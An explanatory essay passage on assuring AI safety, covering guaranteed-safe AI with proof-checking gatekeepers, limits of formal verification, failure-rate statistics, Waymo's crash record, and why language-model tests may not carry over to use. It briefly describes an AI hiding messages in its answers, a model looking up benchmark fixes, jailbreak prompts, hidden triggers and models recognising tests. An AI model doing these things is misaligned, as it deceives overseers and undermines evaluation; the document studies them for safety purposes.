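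For large networks, nobody can currently prove the claims that testing can't establish. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore allow the network to remain unverified, as long as a proof covers its outputs. In the version Omohundro favours, the AI proposes an action with a proof that it is safe, and a *gatekeeper* lets the action through only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a few hundred lines of code can do the checking.

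### World model, specification and verifier

In this proposal, a system is *guaranteed safe* if a verifier has produced a quantitative guarantee that the system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the verifier, the specification and the world model by how much safety each would provide.

The scale for world models starts with no explicit model, which leaves all assumptions about the world implicit in the training data. The higher levels are, in order, machine-learned simulators that nobody can interpret, models that human experts have audited, and models with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics. Tegmark and Omohundro aim for the physical end of the scale. They want engineers to build larger systems from sensors, memory chips and processors that each come with a physics-based proof. But even a perfect model of physics would not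 be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

Humans are harder still to model, because the model would have to be both accurate and readable. The proposal deals with this by listing what a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring safety in every listed case. For example, the car's model could allow a pedestrian to step off the kerb at any moment, in any direction, at up to 3 m/s. Someone standing two metres from the car's path could then enter it in two thirds of a second. If the car must be able to stop by then, it can pass at no more than about 12 km/h. The guarantee would be easy to believe, but the car would be too slow for most buyers.

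A system's specification can range from nothing to a complete encoding of everything people want. In between are human judges' opinions, rules in ordinary language that an AI interprets, and hand-written formal rules for narrow properties. Engineers routinely write such formal rules for robots and medical devices. To write them for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, they would need a formal definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice.

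An obvious shortcut is to specify something measurable that usually accompanies harm. This can fail once a capable system optimises against it, as with the vacuum cleaner that empties its dirt to clean it up again. A machine could also learn the specification from human judgements, but many specifications can fit the same judgements, even with unlimited data. The specification would then be another learned model that somebody has to verify.

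For verifiers there are eleven levels, from 0 to 10. The first six cover no guarantee at all and various kinds of testing. The rest would give the car guarantees like these:

| Kind of guarantee | What an engineer could claim about the car | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate that converges | The estimated crash rate is 1%, and it would approach the true rate if the computation ran forever | 6–7 |
| Known coverage after a finite time | The search has covered 99.9% of the situations in the model | 8 |
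| Sound bound | The probability of a crash is at most 1% | 9 |
| Proof | The car never crashes | 9, or 10 if people can read and check the proof |

Each claim holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, but their definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows estimates that converge. Nora Ammann, a co-author, concedes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that one can't trust any particular value of such an estimate, because the computation may so far have missed a whole type of failure. For someone who has to decide today, this kind of guarantee is hardly better than a long test in a simulator, which can also miss failures. Most of the simulated batches of ACAS Xu encounters, for example, contained no collision, though others did.

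### When the model is wrong

Ammann was replying mainly to two critics. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that any proof will cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose developers had guarantees that its software would run as designed but no proof that it would land safely. The other critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, maintains a widely used software-testing library. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers overstate what it can do.

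Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. Engineers can use a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows everything the world might do and possibly more. In the car's proof, they could replace "the brakes deliver 5 m/s²" with "the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s²". The same certificate works with b = 3, because stronger brakes only increase the margin. However, the car must then start braking 67 metres away even when the road is dry. Bounds also help with another of Dickson's complaints, that a proof about the world would need complete data about its starting state. If the distance sensor may be wrong by a metre, the controller can subtract a metre from its reading.

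This is a good answer to the objection that models are inexact, but someone still has to show that the model allows everything that might happen. On ice the brakes might deliver only 1 m/s², and the car would need 200 metres to stop. Engineers can't prove mathematically how slippery roads get. They have to measure roads, and they can measure only some of them, so the proof still depends on a sample, though of roads rather than drives.

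Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point in general terms: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather people spent the time asking directly what might go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The problem does move, which helps if the new question is easier to answer. For the car, a question about how a network behaves in countless traffic situations becomes one about brakes and roads. Engineers can study brakes without the network, keep watching them while the car is in use, and reuse the results for next year's network. For a chatbot, the question of whether its advice is harmful would become the question of whether a model of everyone who might read the advice is correct, which is no easier to answer.

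The most heated disagreement concerns machines that synthesise DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds takes Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for a proof that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, and says this would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that they meant a proof that the machine can make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board.

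Omohundro's version is feasible because the specification only requires comparing a sequence with a list. The board would still have to judge the biology from experiments and experience. The theorem covers whether the machine follows the board's decisions, which helps if a stranger orders a pathogen but not if the board misjudges a sequence.

Ammann goes further and suggests showing that a virus can't infect people by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies and that it is beyond current capabilities. The test illustrates over-approximation well, because it doesn't require predicting the course of a disease. But it works only if the model includes every way into a cell. It also covers only viruses, and people can put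 synthetic DNA into bacteria, many of which cause disease without entering human cells.

Critics also doubt the specifications. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann quotes, holds that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect account of what one doesn't know. Ammann responds that one can specify which states a particular system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, without defining safety in general. She considers the approach suitable for electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but not for chatbots. This is a large concession, because chatbots and the agents that companies build on the same models prompted much of the recent concern.

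Omohundro replies more broadly that critics have the implication backwards. He claims that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit whatever holes it has. He doesn't claim that formal methods make safety easy. His argument is plausible for software that is exposed to attack, where a single flaw can be enough, but it doesn't follow that every system worth building can be proved safe. Attackers who face a verified program will also look for assumptions in the proof that don't hold on the actual machine.

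### How long a guarantee lasts, and for which machine

Dickson expects that guarantees about the physical world will hold "over short periods of time" at best. A formula in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper helps to explain why. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε = 1/10,000 and a controller runs ten times a second, the formula gives 99% over ten seconds (100 steps) but less than 3% over an hour (36,000 steps). A guarantee that low is useless, though the true probability may be far higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to a crash.

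Ammann thinks short guarantees can still be very useful. Operators can approve a system for a limited time and shut it down unless someone verifies it again. They can also keep a simple backup controller and prove only that it could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two. For the car, this means checking whether it could still stop if the network stays in control for another tenth of a second. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 metres in that time. A runtime monitor can switch to the backup when observations stop matching the model.

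Renewing a guarantee helps if each new proof uses fresh information, such as a measurement of the road, that makes the model less likely to be wrong. Without such information, the probabilities for 360 ten-second guarantees in a row multiply to the same 3%. A backup controller also needs a safe action to take. A car can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. The handover may also come too late if harm takes years to appear.

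A very capable AI could also satisfy the specification and still do harm, for example by hiding a message in the details of its answer. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. But most engineering problems have many acceptable solutions, so a task would need extra rules to single one out. As a weaker alternative, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the AI's choice among solutions can carry.

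Finally, Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It might contain a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system.

An early version of the cryptographic part exists. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software that can prove that a specific language model produced a specific reply. The developers tried it on a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds, and producing proofs took about 72 times as much work per graphics processor as running the model normally. An inspector could use such a proof to confirm that a company is serving the model it submitted for approval, but it would provide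 no evidence that the model behaves well. The developers also decline to guarantee that their paper, formal protocol and running code all match, so Dickson's question also applies to the tool.

### Two older arguments against program proofs

Computer scientists had much of this argument about ordinary programs decades ago. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read its proof, look for mistakes, simplify it and use the result in their own work, not merely because a proof exists. De Millo and colleagues concluded that proofs about programs can't earn the same confidence, because they are too long and dull for anyone to treat this way.

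Mathematicians have since begun to accept proofs that nobody reads. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose checker tests every logical step. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof. The checker's core is small, and programmers have written it independently in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

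This weakens the 1979 argument, because careful scrutiny of a small checker can replace scrutiny of each proof. People still have to scrutinize the statement being proved. Mathematicians have studied the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 and agree on what it means, but the specification of a new program may run to many pages that only a few people have read. If the specification is wrong, even a flawless proof that the program meets it is of little use.

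The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do when it runs a program. People can prove theorems about the program as a logical structure, but whether the machine will behave as the theorems assume is an empirical question that deduction cannot answer with certainty.

Attackers have since confirmed this by exploiting the physical properties of hardware to break some verified systems, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. In the best-known attack of this kind, Rowhammer, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Tegmark and Omohundro respond by extending the proofs down to the chips. That makes attacks harder, but the proof then depends on a model of the chip. The definition of guaranteed safe AI accommodates Fetzer's point by making every guarantee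 relative to a world model, but the word "guaranteed" can still mislead readers who overlook that qualification.

### What cheaper proofs have changed

The British government has funded the most direct attempt to build such systems. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published the plan for the Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024, with David Dalrymple as director. The programme was meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

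ARIA has changed both the method and the goal of its Safeguarded AI programme. In November 2025 it dropped the plan to train specialised AI systems to write models and proofs. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of these skills would soon arrive anyway. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

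Dalrymple was right that general-purpose models would learn to write proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Smith (2026) gives the volume of proofs in his title, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash, which is called fuzzing. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into specifications and then wrote the proofs, and Rocq, an independent proof assistant, checked them.

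The work also exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Random tests are very unlikely to reach such a case, while a proof has to cover it. This strongly supports the claim that tests miss rare failures, at least in ordinary software.

The proofs are narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that in a modelled computer, for inputs under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An image decoder could meet that standard and still turn every photograph upside down. Anthropic warns that the verified software isn't free of bugs.

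"Does not crash" is an unusually convenient specification because it is almost the same for every program. Most properties that users care about depend on what the particular program is for, which somebody has to work out. Researchers at Anthropic measured how much this matters on a small sample of 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). They had a Claude model write informal proofs of correctness. This method found all 21 bugs when the researchers told the model the rule, but 8 when the model had to infer it from the code.

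Some fields already have good specifications. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) verified cryptographic code against such specifications. Tools translated the code into Lean, existing libraries supplied mathematical definitions of what it should compute, and AI systems completed the proofs. When software has no such definitions, developers may be tempted to let the AI write the specification too.

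*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains why it is risky to rely on AI systems to write formal models of existing software. In one benchmark of this task, nearly all the formal models were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When asked to model one program, Claude returned essentially a textbook description of the algorithm, which had little to do with the program.

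A false specification can make a proof easier. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, an AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The system added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim no longer applied to any case, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but anyone can check this example by hand.

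Easy proofs of ordinary code help even less with learned models. The program that runs a neural network performs much the same multiplications whatever the parameters are, so a proof that the program never crashes holds equally for a controller that brakes in time and one that brakes late.

Ammann's plan proposes another way AI could help with learned controllers, called *neural certificates*, in which a second network serves the same purpose as the margin m in the car's proof. Training searches for a suitable function, and a small, trusted checker confirms that it has the required properties. The safety certificates in the 2026 verification contest show that this can work for small networks with up to six inputs. If a controller runs part of a power grid, engineers can put their equations for the grid into the proof, but nobody has such equations for people, who make up most of a chatbot's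 surroundings.

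## How much does a clean test record establish?

When nobody can write equations for a system's surroundings, engineers can still run the system there and count how often it fails. A long record without failures often supports a weaker claim than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and no trial affects another. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest p that is still plausible after n clean trials, statisticians usually look for the value that would have given such a record only a 5% chance:

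(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. This means that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. It doesn't mean that the true rate is 3%, or that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower.

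Engineers therefore need three million clean trials to support a claim of at most one failure in a million. One million is not enough, because a system that fails once in a million trials on average has a 37% chance of completing a million without failure. In the ACAS Xu simulations, a single clean batch of 1.5 million encounters would have supported an upper bound of two collisions per million, about forty times the rate across all hundred batches.

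Good systems can also miss this requirement. A system with one-tenth of the target failure rate has a 26% chance of failing at least once in those three million trials. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would then need about 4.7 million trials in total.

### Road deaths

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the RAND Corporation, treating each mile as a trial and each death as a failure. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their figure for human drivers as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

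This would show only that the cars are probably no worse than people. Showing that they are better can take much longer. If the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human one, it takes about 5 billion miles to distinguish the difference from chance. Over that distance, one would expect about 43 deaths instead of 54. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

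RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road. Whoever approves them would then have to do so before the best evidence was available.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft controls have to meet much stricter requirements. By the rule of three, showing that a controller fails at most once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine. Ten thousand machines running continuously would need 34 years.

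In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli worked through such requirements at NASA and looked for ways around them. One is to test faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, they calculate that about 16 months of testing could be enough to establish a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. But a flight controller receives ten or more inputs every second, so tests at that speed would run no faster than real time. Engineers can now run many simulations in parallel, but the simulated hours count only if the simulator reproduces the conditions the aircraft will meet, so the reliability claim depends on a model of the world, as a proof does.

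Another way to estimate reliability is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to below 0.08% over six stages of debugging. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level. The 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause failures, so testers wait longer and longer for each one.

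Finally, several teams could write the same program separately, and the system could use the output that most versions agree on. If the versions failed independently, multiplying their small failure probabilities would give a tiny probability that they fail together. Butler and Finelli object that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates, so engineers still can't show by testing that the system is reliable enough.

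Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, reaches a similar verdict: Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that one can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". In 1993 he and Lorenzo Strigini gave a simple calculation that makes the point. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees T hours without failure. For that observer, the chance of another s clean hours is

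T/(T + s).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is one half, and the chance of a further billion is about one in a million.

### What prior evidence adds

Before road tests begin, engineers usually have some idea of how often the car will fail, because they know how they designed it, what they have proved about its parts and how it did in simulation. Bayesian inference can express this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then update it with the test results.

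Nobody has a complete prior, and the choice of prior can matter a great deal. A flat prior, which favours no failure rate over another, gives 95% confidence that a car's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate after 275 million clean miles, the same distance as before. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near zero and gives the same confidence after 176 million. The 99-million-mile reduction comes entirely from the choice of prior, without any new evidence about the car. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself justify less driving.

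*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which engineers state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as how confident they are that the failure rate is below some value. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Let h be the human fatality rate per mile, and suppose the engineers are 90% sure before any road test that their car's rate is at most h/10. They want to become 95% sure that it is no higher than h. The most pessimistic prior puts the whole 90% at exactly h/10. It puts the remaining 10% just above h, where an unacceptable car has its best chance of passing the test. After n clean miles, the odds that the car is acceptable are

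(0.9/0.1) × e^(−nh/10) / e^(−nh) = 9 × e^(0.9nh).

The engineers can be 95% sure, meaning odds of 19 to 1, after about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If they start out only 50% sure, they need 300 million miles by the same calculation.

So the entire reduction in test miles comes from the engineers' confidence before the test. If they claimed 90% when the evidence warranted 50%, the 76 million clean miles justify a confidence of only 68%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) therefore presents the method as an advantage when the car's design allows strong expectations of safety. A proof that an emergency brake works could help justify those expectations, so verifying part of the car can shorten the test of the whole.

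### The record of driverless cars

The best case so far for accepting a learned system on its record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars rely heavily on neural networks. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The cars did have crashes, and human drivers have enough of them for a direct comparison of rates. Waymo publishes one for five urban areas, counting crashes whoever was at fault:

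| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. The figures are 7 and 93 for crashes with pedestrians, and 9 and 65 for crashes with cyclists. The relative gap is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169. Those include cases where another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind, which even a very good driver can't always prevent.

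These differences are much too large for chance to explain. Even the top row, based on only about three Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had 58, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99% fewer crashes. That interval accounts only for chance, not for Waymo's choices about how to make the comparison fair. Waymo adjusted the human rates to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for all injuries, because drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. It couldn't adjust for the time of day.

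Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this analysis in peer-reviewed journals, most recently over 56.7 million miles. The main outside check is Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Self-driving car companies have had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% qualified, including 64 that involved a Waymo with no driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

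Their results are much less certain where there were few crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes. For crashes with cyclists, it was 19% higher, but there were only three such crashes, so the interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

The check is only partly independent. Waymo supplied the mileage, which no law requires companies to publish, and companies wrote the crash reports. Waymo also features a statement from the IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". But the researchers chose their own method, and hiding many serious crashes from police, insurers and the press would be difficult. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types, across every company that reports. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, although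 the mix can't show how often crashes happen.

Waymo's advantage in injuries is partly due to having fewer people to hurt, since 31 of the 64 Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' comparison were empty. This can't account for the whole difference, because airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo, fell by about as much. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that replacing typical drivers with Waymos reduces crashes, but a sober, attentive driver might also beat it by a wide margin.

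We can't yet tell from the record whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. A two-car collision may kill one person but involves two vehicles, so a fair comparison counts the vehicles in fatal crashes for both Waymo and human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 4,895 vehicles with human drivers were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six vehicles in fatal crashes over its 271.3 million miles.

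Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counts three fatal collisions involving Waymos by late August 2026, none of them found to be the Waymo's fault. One happened that month in Dallas, where a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026), so at most two fall within the miles up to June. That is fewer than the six expected at the human rate, but a fleet with that rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This is a rough estimate because the mix of cities has changed since 2024. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

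The evidence on injuries is strong enough that a proof about the network would add little to the case for these cars on these streets. That was possible because ordinary crashes are frequent enough to count and rarely catastrophic, and human drivers' crash record provides a comparison. A system whose first serious failure could kill thousands of people has none of these advantages.

A new version of Waymo's software has no crash record yet, so even Waymo bases the decision to release it on a *safety case*, a structured argument that combines many kinds of evidence, rather than on the company's past record. In one study, Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

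### What the arithmetic assumes

In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a message in which Strigini defends RAND's conclusion but notes that it assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". The rule of three depends on that assumption and a few others, and a clean test record can't show when one of them is false.

A clean test record bounds the failure rate in use only if the test cases arise in the same way as the cases in use. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with hardly any snow. If a tenth of next year's miles were on snow, the record would provide no bound on the crash rate for that tenth, however many dry miles the cars had driven. The problem is harder for language models, because users keep thinking of new things to ask.

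The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a developer runs three million simulated tests, made up of 3,000 situations with a thousand small variations of each. If all the variations of a situation pass or fail together, the tests count as only 3,000 trials, and the bound is one failure in a thousand rather than one in a million. Cars in the same fleet share software, so a new kind of roadwork could make many of them fail on the same day.

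A test record includes only the failures that observers notice. If they notice only one in ten, the bound rises from 3/n to 30/n. The record also depends on what they look for. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and queried a remote worker, who wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals. The car then drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. Nobody crashed, so the incident doesn't appear in any of the crash rates above, though a child could have been crossing.

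Finally, the system must stay the same. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software, and Waymo says that separating them would leave too few miles for each. Strictly, the count for a new version starts at zero. Most updates are probably improvements, but the school-bus violations show why we can't assume so. Waymo issued a software fix, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known violations happened after the date when Waymo said the fix was fully in place. In November 2026 the American road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

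Statisticians can sometimes carry part of an old record over to new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) does this for a car that moves to a new area, again with conservative Bayesian inference. The method reduces the number of new miles needed if evidence other than the old miles, such as weather or traffic data, gives good reason to think that the new area is no more dangerous than the old one.

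## Do test results carry over to use?

The assumptions behind a clean test record are harder to meet for a language model than for a car, partly because the model may answer differently when a conversation looks like a test. Researchers have begun to measure how far current models depart from these assumptions.

### When the cases change

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in reply to one in 1,000 medical questions and one in a million other questions. If 1% of the test questions are medical, testers will find about 11 failures per million questions. If 20% of customers' questions are medical, the rate in use will be about 201 per million, although the model hasn't changed. Testers can correct for this kind of distribution shift if they know the failure rate for each type of question and the new mix, but they can't correct for a type of question nobody thought to include.

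Tests of programming ability also differ from real use. SWE-bench Pro, a widely used test, takes its tasks from the history of real software projects, so somebody has already written each solution, and the model can often find it on the web or in the project's records. Customers mostly want changes that nobody has made yet. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, studied this problem in June 2026. According to hyrax.dev (2026), a software vendor's blog, Cursor found that Opus 4.8 Max, a version of Anthropic's Claude, had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked access to the project history and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

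Both scores come from tests, so we can't infer from the 73.0% how often the model succeeds for customers. Still, removing a single difference between test and use lowered its score by 14 points. The model had looked up the answers to about 55% of all the tasks, and since its score fell by much less than that, it could evidently solve most of those tasks without help.

Attackers deliberately change which inputs a system receives. A clean test record may be a fair guide to what ordinary users will see, but someone who finds a rare prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards can send it repeatedly or post it online, and most of those requests may succeed. Judging this risk requires knowing how long skilled attackers searched and what they found, which a count of failures in random tests can't show.

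### Failures too rare for the test

A test of a few thousand prompts can miss a failure that would occur every day among billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt might produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer, which an ordinary test would probably miss. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of the harmful answer for each prompt, which they call its *elicitation probability*. For one specific answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives each successive word, even if it is one in a million.

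They then extrapolate from the worst prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, one prompt in 10,000 reaches about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 reaches about 1 in 60. In general, if one prompt in n has an elicitation probability of at least p(n), the forecast is

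ln(1/p(n)) = C × n⁻ᵏ,

where the researchers fit C and k to the ten worst prompts in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

The researchers tested the method on several Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From a set of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability that any single prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts in the smaller set. In a more realistic experiment, they sampled complete answers and checked them for useful information. Their predictions of whether any prompt would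 succeed in more than half of its attempts were correct 75% of the time.

Risk can also build up from a great many prompts that each have a tiny chance of producing a harmful answer.

This method uses more information from each trial than the rule of three, which counts only passes and failures, but its forecasts are reliable only if the curve continues. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use spans six. They also drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source. So the method helps with rare failures but not with distribution shift, and it can't predict the effect of a secret trigger phrase if no test prompt comes close to it. Developers can use a forecast that is accurate within a factor of ten to decide where to look harder, but it is a weak basis for approving a system whose first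 failure would be a disaster.

### When the system can recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if the conversation looks like a test, whereas a car's brakes work the same way during an inspection as at any other time. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describes a study that Apollo and OpenAI published that September. The researchers read the reasoning that models write before they answer. They compared an early and a late version of a model from one experimental run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. The reasoning showed awareness of a test 2% of the time in the early version and 20.6% of the time in the late one.

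*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that mentions of testing roughly doubled between two versions of an open model that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. This supports the idea that this kind of training can cause the increase. The rates also depend on the test. Hobbhahn mentions 1% or 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while other Apollo tests of the same model produced rates of up to a third.

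A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 12 models directly whether each of 746 conversations came from a test or from real use. Given one conversation of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

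These scores depend partly on how researchers measure them. Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set of questions, rather than questions chosen for each model, could lower a model's score by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models also tended to judge a conversation as real if one of the Claude models had written the replies. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly.

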